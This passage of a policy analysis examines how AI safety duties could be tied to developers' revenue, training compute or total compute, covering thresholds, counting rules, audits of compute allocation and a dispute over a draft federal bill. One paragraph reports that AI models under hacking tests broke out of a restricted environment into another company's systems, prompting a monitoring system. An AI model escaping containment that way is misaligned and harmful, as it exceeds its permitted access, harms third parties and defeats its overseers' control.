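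The link could break if demand fell. Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. If its sales dropped by half, the floor would also drop by half, but the company would still have to pay for most of its chips. It could use the chips no longer needed to serve customers to train stronger models, so it would owe less safety work while having more computing power available for research.

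A price war could have a similar effect. If a developer cut its prices by 90 percent and its customers used the models five times as much, its revenue would halve while opportunities for misuse increased.

### Lowering reported revenue

Developers sell much of their AI through cloud companies, which keep part of the price. When a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer might report $100 in revenue and count the $20 as a cost (gross reporting), or report $80 in revenue (net reporting). Anthropic reports sales through Amazon, Microsoft and Google gross, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI treats certain cloud sales differently, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. A revenue floor would therefore put different burdens on two developers with the same customers and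 prices. The reporting method can also decide whether a developer is covered at all. If cloud companies keep 20 percent of $600 million in sales, the developer reports $600 million gross, which is above the state threshold, or $480 million net, which is below it.

Companies can't just pick the lower figure. American accounting rules require a seller to report the full price if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and only its own share if it arranges someone else's sale. A developer could still rewrite its contracts so that the cloud company became the seller. The state laws don't define "gross revenues", so companies could dispute what the term covers. Counting whatever the final customer pays for the developer's models would close this loophole, though the regulator would need figures from the cloud companies to check the total.

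Developers have less room to avoid the threshold by changing when they record revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that much of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, and that the company records it as customers use the service. A developer with revenue just under $500 million in December could encourage customers to put off large jobs until January, but that would only move the revenue into the next year, and a growing company would soon cross the threshold anyway.

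The delay in the state laws matters more. A developer that earned $450 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not face the strictest duties until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act would shorten this wait by checking the previous 36 months on the first day of every month. A minimum for safety spending could also be based on recent quarters, but it would then rise and fall with sales. Safety teams are hard to build and dismiss every three months.

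Where the law adds affiliates together, a company gains little by splitting in two. A more careful scheme would separate research from sales. Suppose an independent laboratory trains a model and licenses it for $20 million a year to a sales company that earns $3 billion from it. If no one controls both, the laboratory has too little revenue to qualify as a large frontier developer, and the sales company does not qualify because it has never trained a frontier model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* address this arrangement by defining a "person" to include a group of persons "acting in concert". SB 53's own list of definitions has no such wording.

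The FRONTIER Act defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. The state laws avoid the problem by covering control held "directly or indirectly", and Congress could copy that wording.

### The Universal Service Fund

The United States has decades of experience with a percentage charge on revenue. The Universal Service Fund pays for telephone and internet service in rural areas, for poor households, and for schools, libraries and rural clinics. Telecommunications companies contribute a share of what customers pay them for interstate and international service. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets that share by a calculation that is, in essence:

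rate = money the fund needs / revenue subject to the charge

The rate rose from about 6 percent in early 2000 to 38.1 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Over those years, the fund's spending grew and the revenue subject to the charge fell by more than half. For example, in round figures, a fund that needs $5 billion from a base of $80 billion must charge about 6 percent. If its needs rise to $8 billion, the rate rises to 10 percent. If the base then shrinks to $20 billion, the rate reaches 40 percent, even though spending is still $8 billion.

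The base shrank because people stopped paying for long-distance calls and started paying for broadband, which the FCC does not charge. Companies that sell telephone and internet service together must divide the price between the two, and they owe nothing on the part they assign to the internet. Companies usually pass the charge on in their bills, so a higher rate makes the remaining telephone service more expensive and gives customers another reason to drop it.

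A floor based on AI revenue could shrink in the same way. Suppose a software company sells a $30 office subscription that includes an AI assistant. If it attributes $5 of the price to AI instead of $15, its floor falls by two-thirds. Unlike the FCC's rate, a fixed percentage wouldn't rise to make up the difference, so the company would do less safety work. If a regulator tripled the rate to compensate, the burden would fall hardest on companies that sell only AI, because they have no other product to assign revenue to.

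New York and Illinois have already created a small charge that could work like the Universal Service Fund's. Both laws divide their administrative costs among large frontier developers in "pro rata" shares, but neither charging clause specifies what the shares are based on. If they are based on revenue, a conglomerate will pay most of the bill, and whenever one company drops below the threshold, the others will pay more.

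In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the fund, rejecting a claim that Congress had unlawfully handed over its taxing power by letting the FCC set the rate. The ruling offers some reassurance that a federal agency could be allowed to adjust a safety floor. Fixing the revenue base has been harder. The FCC and Congress have discussed extending the charge to broadband for years without doing it. Lawmakers could avoid that problem by counting all of a company's revenue from the start, as the state laws do, because shifting revenue between products would then make no difference. But that would bring back the problem of counting Alphabet's advertising revenue.

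## Tying safety duties to the compute used to train a model

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a property of the model itself. It does not depend on a company's advertising sales, so it also works as a basis for safety duties at a laboratory that sells nothing.

### The case for counting operations

The argument starts from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's errors. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its average error, called loss, falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) add that lower loss tends to bring more ability, and that more ability brings more risk, because people can use many skills to do harm and because they rely more heavily on a capable model.

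The relationship between loss and ability is less regular. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from LawAI, cites arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and would disappear if tests gave partial credit. The article argues that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. If dangerous skills also arrive in jumps, a duty that rises smoothly with compute will be too weak just after such a skill appears.

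The practical advantages of using compute are easier to defend. A developer can estimate training compute from the planned size of the model and amount of data, whereas capability can't be tested until a model exists. A cloud company can confirm how much computing power a customer used without learning how the model works. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised chips, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

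Heim and Koessler also consider training compute hard to game. A developer that uses the same method with less compute gets a weaker model, so compute and risk fall together. Spending and revenue lack this property, since a company can move an engineer to another budget without changing the model. The argument assumes that the method stays the same, but a developer can change it in several ways.

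Despite these advantages, Heim and Koessler would use training compute only to select models for closer examination. They think it generally shouldn't determine which safeguards a model needs, because it is too crude a proxy for risk. By the same reasoning, it is a poor basis for setting how much safety work a developer must do.

### Making a count

For a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is:

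training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers the model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the error.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

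6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American states' 10^26. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these models the formula should count only the parameters in use. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion on each token, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. An auditor who mistakenly entered the full trillion would get 1.2 × 10^26, above both.

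Another method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip running at its top speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. In a real training run, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of top speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about 13 weeks to reach 10^25 operations. An auditor could calculate the total this way from a cloud company's records and compare it with the result from the formula. If the chips performed far more operations than the formula implies, the developer would have to explain what else it used them for.

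Neither method has an agreed standard. Heim and Koessler thought the exact choice unimportant because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, an error of 30 percent equals a little over two months of growth. Such an error hardly matters for a coverage test, but it would change a proportional floor by the same 30 percent.

A rule could reduce this effect by raising the rate with each tenfold increase in compute, for example from 5 percent at 10^25 to 10 percent at 10^26 and 15 percent at 10^27. A developer that left out 30 percent of a 10^27 count would then lower its rate only from 15 to about 14.2 percent. However, a real fourfold increase in compute would raise the rate by only three percentage points.

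### Europe's presumption at 10^25

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because comparing models this way takes judgment, Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

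The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Article 52 lets the developer argue in its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether the developer has shown this. The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include its size, its test results and its number of users.

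An early version of California's SB 1047 left a similar decision to the developer. According to *thoughts on sb 1047*, a company could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it determined that its model could not cause massive harm. The company then had to send its reasoning to a new state office.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but the 10^25 figure stays fixed until someone amends it. Leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The law therefore presumes that a new model trained with just over 10^25 operations matches the capabilities of models trained with a hundred times as much compute. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council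 can block. It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware among the reasons for doing so.

It is unclear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that rising algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower it. One reason to raise it is that better methods and cheaper chips also bring smaller companies over it. Another is that regulators may learn that models near the threshold do little harm. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand that misuse.

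Under Article 3(64), only models close to the most capable ones have high-impact capabilities, which is a reason to raise the figure. Defining these capabilities relative to other models is a weakness if the purpose is to track danger. A model that could help someone design a pathogen does not become safe when a rival releases a better one, although defenders may have better tools by then.

### The American line at 10^26

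President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first working compute threshold, at 10^26 operations. Companies developing models above it had to notify the government, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, but SB 1047 and a federal rule on exporting model weights, which Casper and colleagues cite, had already adopted the threshold. California, New York and Illinois now use it too, but their laws have no equivalent of the European right to rebut.

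To keep its compute threshold from going out of date, the early version of SB 1047 also covered a model trained with less compute if the developer expected it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Without amendment, the bill would have covered models trained with less and less compute as methods improved. But developers would have had to forecast their models' performance, so the test would have lost some of the certainty that makes compute attractive.

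A bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would have used compute to sort systems into tiers. According to *RTFB*, systems that used less than 10^24 FLOP in their final training run would initially have counted as low-concern.

No known model had reached 10^26 when Biden signed the order. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that about ten notable models would be above that level by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The leading models are now at about 10^27, ten times the threshold. If their training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will rise tenfold about every 20 months.

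Under a coverage test, this growth means more models to supervise each year. A safety floor whose rate rose with training compute would become stricter for the whole industry, even if no company gained on its rivals. That may be what its drafters want, but it depends on training runs continuing to grow. The LawAI article lists reasons they might not, including cost, the supply of chips, and estimates that developers will have used all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. If training runs stopped growing and developers found other ways to improve their models, the floor would stop rising while the models kept getting more capable.

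### What a developer can leave out

A count also depends on which work belongs to a model's training. Estimates usually include only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from a huge and varied body of text. Developers do much more than that. For example, one might use these amounts of compute:

- 8 × 10^25 operations for the final pre-training run
- 2 × 10^25 for an earlier run that it abandoned
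- 4 × 10^25 to train a teacher model for distillation
- 1.5 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, meaning text written by a model for use in training
- 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers
- 0.5 × 10^25 for training that only teaches it to refuse dangerous requests

| Counting rule | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run only | 8 × 10^25 | No |
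| Original run and all later training of the model | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training, synthetic data and later training that adds capability | 10.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Everything except work that only reduces risk | 16.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

For the same model, the largest total is about twice the smallest. The third rule follows Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, an explanatory passage that counts activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples, but not abandoned runs or teacher models, so a developer could argue about whether either counts.

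Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training compute and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total. The most it added in any case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14 percent. Other companies also fine-tune the same model many times, and each would have to measure the compute again. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If so, a model can become far more capable while its compute count barely changes. Their percentages also predate o1 and later reasoning models, which depend heavily on reinforcement learning.

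Casper and colleagues take the opposite view. They propose seven accounting principles, the first of which is to count all the computing a project used, including operations that the final model didn't strictly need, such as multiplications by zero. Discarded versions count too, because a developer that trains several models and keeps the best has used all of them to find it. Two more principles, which also apply to spending, exempt free, openly available resources and work that only reduces risks to society.

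The other four concern how to measure and when to revise. Developers may estimate what they can't measure, as when they pay to use another company's model and can only infer its compute from the price. They must itemise the compute count as they do costs. Cost and compute should have separate thresholds, and crossing either should bring a model under the rules, so that developers can less easily escape them by switching between machine-generated and human data. Finally, regulators should revisit the figures and the counting rules regularly, for instance every three or six months.

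Casper and colleagues wrote some of these principles in response to guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's method counts only end-to-end training and leaves out discarded branches and repeated calculations. Heim and Koessler recommend following it. They are probably right that the omissions matter little while no duty depends on the count. Once a duty depends on it, developers have a reason to move work into whatever the rule leaves out, which Casper and colleagues designed their principles to prevent. Even under their broad rule, if a company's basic research produces a technique that it later uses in three models, it is unclear how much of the research counts toward each.

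Even with a complete count of the compute used for each model, a floor would let a developer stay under it by dividing its work among several models. A developer that trains ten models at 9 × 10^24 operations each uses almost as much compute as one that trains a single model at 10^26, but none of the ten is above even the European line. Adding the ten together would prevent this, but ten unrelated weak models are less dangerous than one strong one.

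### Distillation and inference

Suppose a company uses distillation to train a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, many of them generated by a teacher model that took 10^27 operations to train. By the formula, training the smaller model took 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the European threshold. Recital 111 would add the operations used to generate the teacher's text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third as many as training on it, so this usually adds far fewer operations than it took to train the teacher.

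Counting only the smaller model's own training compute understates its ability. Casper and colleagues would add the teacher's whole training run when a developer trains its own teacher, which brings the smaller model well above both thresholds. But this also gives every small model distilled from that teacher a count of at least 10^27, even one that can only summarise emails, so it can greatly overstate a model's ability. If the teacher belongs to another company, the developer may not know how much compute was used to train it.

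The count also leaves out inference compute, which can make the same model more capable. A model of Llama 3.1 405B's size uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for a million tokens, it uses a thousand times as much and may solve a hard problem that the short answer got wrong. Its training compute is 3.8 × 10^25 operations in both cases. A developer can therefore train a smaller model, let it reason for longer, and stay below a threshold that a larger model of similar ability would cross.

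Training compute also doesn't show how widely people use a model. A single answer takes far less computing than training, but the LawAI article notes that answering hundreds of millions of users can eventually take several orders of magnitude more than training did. Under a floor based on training compute, a laboratory that runs 100 copies of a model would owe the same amount as one that runs a million copies, perhaps to speed up its own AI research.

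### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In late 2026, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP became a political argument in Washington. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, had proposed federal rules for models above 10^25 FLOP, but only for developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, these conditions would probably cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

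On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the bill translated the June framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The next day David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the threshold. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

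The draft differs from the June framework in a way that gives this objection some force. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill has two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, but defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 operations. A start-up could therefore become a frontier developer on compute alone. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at $2 a chip-hour, a tenth of the cost of one at 10^26. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the price will probably fall. The burden on them would depend on what the bill requires of the lower tier. In Rijo's summary, the main duties, such as safety plans and outside evaluation, apply to "the biggest AI labs".

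The draft's counting rule may be a bigger problem for start-ups than its threshold. The rule adds the compute used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Read literally, a start-up's model would exceed 10^25 if the company downloaded Llama 3.1 405B and trained it further for an afternoon. A court might decide that the start-up had not "trained" a frontier model in the bill's sense, but the drafters could settle the matter by counting only the compute that the start-up added, or by setting a separate threshold for modified models, as SB 1047 did.

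Cimino's published reply addressed other criticisms, including the effect on state laws and the conditions for blocking a model. The company responds to the criticism about start-ups mainly with the two size conditions in its June framework. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also cited the revenue tests in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as protection for smaller companies, but start-ups dispute this, according to Lawfare.

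Safety advocates, by contrast, complained that the bill asked too little of the companies it covered. Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, writes that the department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The first court order would last 45 days. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

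In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could make the rules stricter. This makes the bill a poor match for a compute threshold, which must be revised often to remain useful.

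The argument resumed after *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation. On 30 November Sacks said that the leading models used about a hundred times more training compute than 10^25 operations, and that large laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small ones. The compute comparison is correct, but it doesn't show that models trained with 10^25 operations are harmless, since a distilled or well-trained model at that level may match one that took far more compute a few years earlier.

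Sacks's point about cost is strongest for duties with a fixed price. An outside evaluation, for example, might cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs OpenAI. A minimum set as a share of each company's computing power would be easier on small companies, because those with fewer chips would owe less.

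## Tying safety duties to a developer's total compute

A developer's total compute includes final training runs, failed runs, small experiments, safety research and the compute used to answer customers. Splitting one training run into ten leaves the total the same. If the developer halves the run instead, any other work it does on the freed chips still counts.

A single training run can use a small part of a developer's total compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure of about 10^27 for leading models therefore doesn't hold for most of Anthropic's models. Yet at $2 a chip-hour, the company's compute bill for the third quarter would have paid for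 roughly 70 runs of 10^26 operations.

The simplest unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip working for one hour:

floor = rate × chip-hours run in the period

A developer that runs 100,000 chips continuously for a 30-day month uses 72 million chip-hours, so a 5 percent floor requires it to spend 3.6 million of them on safety work. If it runs another 20,000 chips the next month, the floor rises to 4.32 million without any official having to revise a threshold. The rule should count the hours chips are used, because a company could otherwise assign its oldest chips to the safety team and leave them switched off.

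The floor could instead be a share of research compute alone, but a developer could then lower it by moving work between categories. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Suppose a developer has 400,000 chips and uses 272,000 of them for research. A 5 percent floor on research compute requires 13,600 chips for safety. If the developer reclassifies 50,000 research chips as customer service, the floor drops to 11,100. A 5 percent floor on total compute requires 20,000 chips either way.

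The drawback is that a popular product raises the minimum safety work a company owes, even if its research hasn't changed. A company that uses nine-tenths of its 400,000 chips to answer customers would owe four times as much safety work as a laboratory that uses all of its 100,000 chips for research, even though the laboratory has two and a half times as many chips working on stronger models.

The rule must also specify which chips count towards each company's total. Google both builds its own models and rents chips to other developers, including Anthropic. Assigning rented chips to the company that runs jobs on them would avoid counting the same computing twice. Google would still need to separate the chips it uses for AI development from those it uses to rank search results and place advertisements.

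### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI pledged to give a new team, over four years, 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Later purchases didn't count, so the pledge would shrink as a share of OpenAI's compute as it bought more.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A single developer's capacity may grow faster or slower. The table shows what would happen to the pledge if a developer's total compute started at 100 units and grew 2.5-fold a year.

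| Years after the pledge | Compute held | Compute pledged | Pledge as a share of the stock | A fifth of the current stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 250 | 20 | 8% | 50 |
| 2 | 625 | 20 | 3.2% | 125 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 20 | 1.3% | 313 |
| 4 | 3,906 | 20 | 0.5% | 781 |

After t years, the share is 20 percent divided by 2.5^t. If the stock grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has grown, the share would fall to 0.3 percent after three years.

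The shrinking share matters if safety research has to keep pace with capability research. Gan assumes that the speed of safety learning depends on its share of compute, regardless of the amount. If so, a constant percentage keeps safety learning at a steady pace, while a fixed stock of chips produces less progress each year.

The pledge was ambiguous in other ways. "Secured" might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. The 20 percent might also be a total for the four years. Spread evenly, that would give the team 5 units a year, and every share in the table's fourth column would be a quarter as large.

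The team did not last long enough for growth in OpenAI's computing power to matter much. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Tying the team's share to a growing total wouldn't have prevented this, since nobody outside the company could check how much the team received.

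### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed checking such promises through verified compute allocation disclosures. Developers would regularly report how they divide their compute, and an outside auditor would check the reports. Larsen and Dean describe the process in detail.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the user. For research jobs, the log also links to the code, the data and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For customer jobs, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the results. The log includes transcripts unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

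Next, the company converts different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 new chips on capability research and 5,000 H100s on safety. Safety's share is 20 percent of the chips, but only 9 percent of the computing power if each new chip does the work of 2.5 H100s. The ratio can also depend on the task. A new chip might be 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at training but four times as fast at generating text, and using the second ratio lowers safety's share to 6 percent. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, which would make it harder to pick the ratio that looked best.

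The company then classifies the work, using AI and human reviewers. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. That includes experiments with algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models and running existing models to help with any of these. The company estimates its idle compute separately, counting spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

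A report would then be published, perhaps every two weeks. It would give the percentages, explain the method, list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate. It would also describe a sample of, say, 30 projects labelled as outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute were mislabelled, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 percent, though the cumulative chance would rise with each new report. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

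Finally, the auditor checks the result. Larsen and Dean argue that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They claim additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under significant adversarial pressure. They also say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

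An error of 6 percent would matter more for a low floor than for a high one. If the error is 6 percent of a developer's total compute, a developer that reports devoting 25 percent to safety might really devote 19 percent, and one that reports 5 percent might devote nothing. An audit with that margin of error could support the 25 percent floor that some AI Futures Project authors have suggested, but it couldn't verify compliance with a floor near the current level of safety work.

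### Which work gives up the compute

Larsen and Dean use the disclosures to support a cap on capability research. Their example shows how a developer might divide its compute before and after such a cap:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
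| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If customer work that feeds into training counts as a capability use, the capability total falls from 66 percent before the change to 20 percent after it. The change frees 46 percentage points, of which 32 go to customers and only 7 to other research. A cap therefore slows the development of stronger models without guaranteeing much safety research. A safety floor guarantees the research but lets the company choose what to cut to make room for it.

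Where the compute for safety comes from affects how much safety the floor provides. In Gan's model, taking compute from customers leaves the pace of capability research unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. Which source takes less service away from customers depends on how the developer divides its compute and on whether customers could use capability research's chips once that research is finished.

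If customers could use all those chips at once, Gan finds that cutting capability research is cheaper when it takes more than about 64 percent of compute. Gan also cites one lab's 2026 accounts, in which paying customers took up at most 27 percent of compute spending, leaving at least 73 percent for other uses. On those figures, the compute should come from capability research. A developer in a close race would probably prefer to cut service to customers or delay new products, so a regulator who accepted Gan's result would need a cap as well as a floor.

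In Gan's scenario, raising safety's share of compute from 5 to about 15 percent, and taking all the extra compute from customer services, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Starting with more than a third of compute in safety and reducing the share later lowers the probability to 51 percent, with the same loss of customer services. These probabilities follow from judgments about risk that Gan put into the model, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the exact numbers.

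### Two figures that look comparable

Two developers have published figures for how much compute they use for safety. According to EconoTimes, an estimated 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety work from 13 to 20 July 2026, while research carried out by AI systems used about 12 percent. OpenAI estimated in August that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

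Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research compute, while OpenAI's is a percentage added to the compute for selected work, so OpenAI does not necessarily devote three times as much of its compute to safety. If OpenAI's monitoring covered jobs that use 100 units of compute, it would add 20 units, or about 17 percent of the resulting 120. If those jobs were only a tenth of the company's compute, the monitoring would make up about 2 percent of the total.

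The two figures also describe different activities. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of a restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI introduced its monitoring system afterward. The 20 percent covers monitoring models as they work, but not research into why they misbehave or OpenAI's two-week pause in one kind of training on its newest models. A company could do no such research and still report a 20 percent overhead.

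Anthropic's figure would be lower as a share of total compute, and a single week is a short sample. If a developer normally uses 100 units a week for research, 6 of them for safety, a large training run that adds 50 units one week would reduce that week's safety share to 4 percent, even if the developer cancelled no safety projects.

Anthropic warned against reading the share as a measure of its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A team of 50 that studies how a model reasons may use fewer chips than five people who run a training experiment. Under any compute floor, a safety team that doesn't need a quarter of the company's chips could meet the requirement by running wasteful experiments, and a shortage of good researchers would make that more likely.

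Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it and monitor such figures. It expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate on a slowdown. To compare companies, the evaluators would need to apply the same definitions and base at each.

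### How a developer could lower the floor or pretend to meet it

If a developer's minimum compute for safety work depends on its total compute, it can't lower that minimum by moving work between research and serving customers. It can still evade the requirement by leaving chips out of the total or counting other work as safety work.

Compute held elsewhere is the main threat to an accurate total. If a developer with 400,000 chips leaves out 100,000 that a partner runs on its behalf, a 5 percent floor for safety falls from 20,000 chips to 15,000. Losing those 5,000 safety chips may matter less than leaving 100,000 chips unaudited. Lifland argues that hidden compute would undermine nearly any rule on AI development, including rules about safeguards, because a company could switch the safeguards off on the hidden compute.

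Large numbers of chips are hard to hide from the companies that sell, house and power them. A UN brief (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify today or in the near future, partly because so few companies have much of it. But inspectors would need access to private records. An analyst at Epoch AI, which specialises in such estimates, says they have no great estimate of how much compute each of the five best-resourced frontier developers uses. Regulators could ask chip sellers and cloud companies for figures to compare with the developer's.

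*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which considers agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, expects that checking only broad figures, such as the split between training and inference, would be insufficient. To check a safety floor, the auditor would have to look at individual jobs, because even an accurate count of chips doesn't show whether the safety team is improving the next product.

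Developers can label capability research as safety research more easily than they can hide chips, and they may do so honestly. A team that makes a model more reliable, for example, may sincerely believe it is doing safety work. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capability research, because they think misclassifying harmless work is much more acceptable than missing a real capability project. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which would spare auditors many arguments about small projects. Under a floor on safety research, however, their approach would give no credit for safety research that also improves models, so a company might drop some of its most useful projects in favour of ones that clearly qualify.

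Lifland and colleagues suggest making companies publish all the work they count as safety. This would deter companies from relabelling other work as safety only if they had to publish promptly, because a method that reaches rivals a year late may already have given its inventor most of the benefit. The requirement is also a weak deterrent for developers that publish their methods anyway, as several makers of downloadable models do.

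Some safety work is too dangerous to publish, such as tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. An auditor could review that work in private, but the public would then have to trust the auditor's account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how much might stay private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones rested on redacted evidence. Compute reports should need fewer redactions, since a percentage reveals less than a research method.

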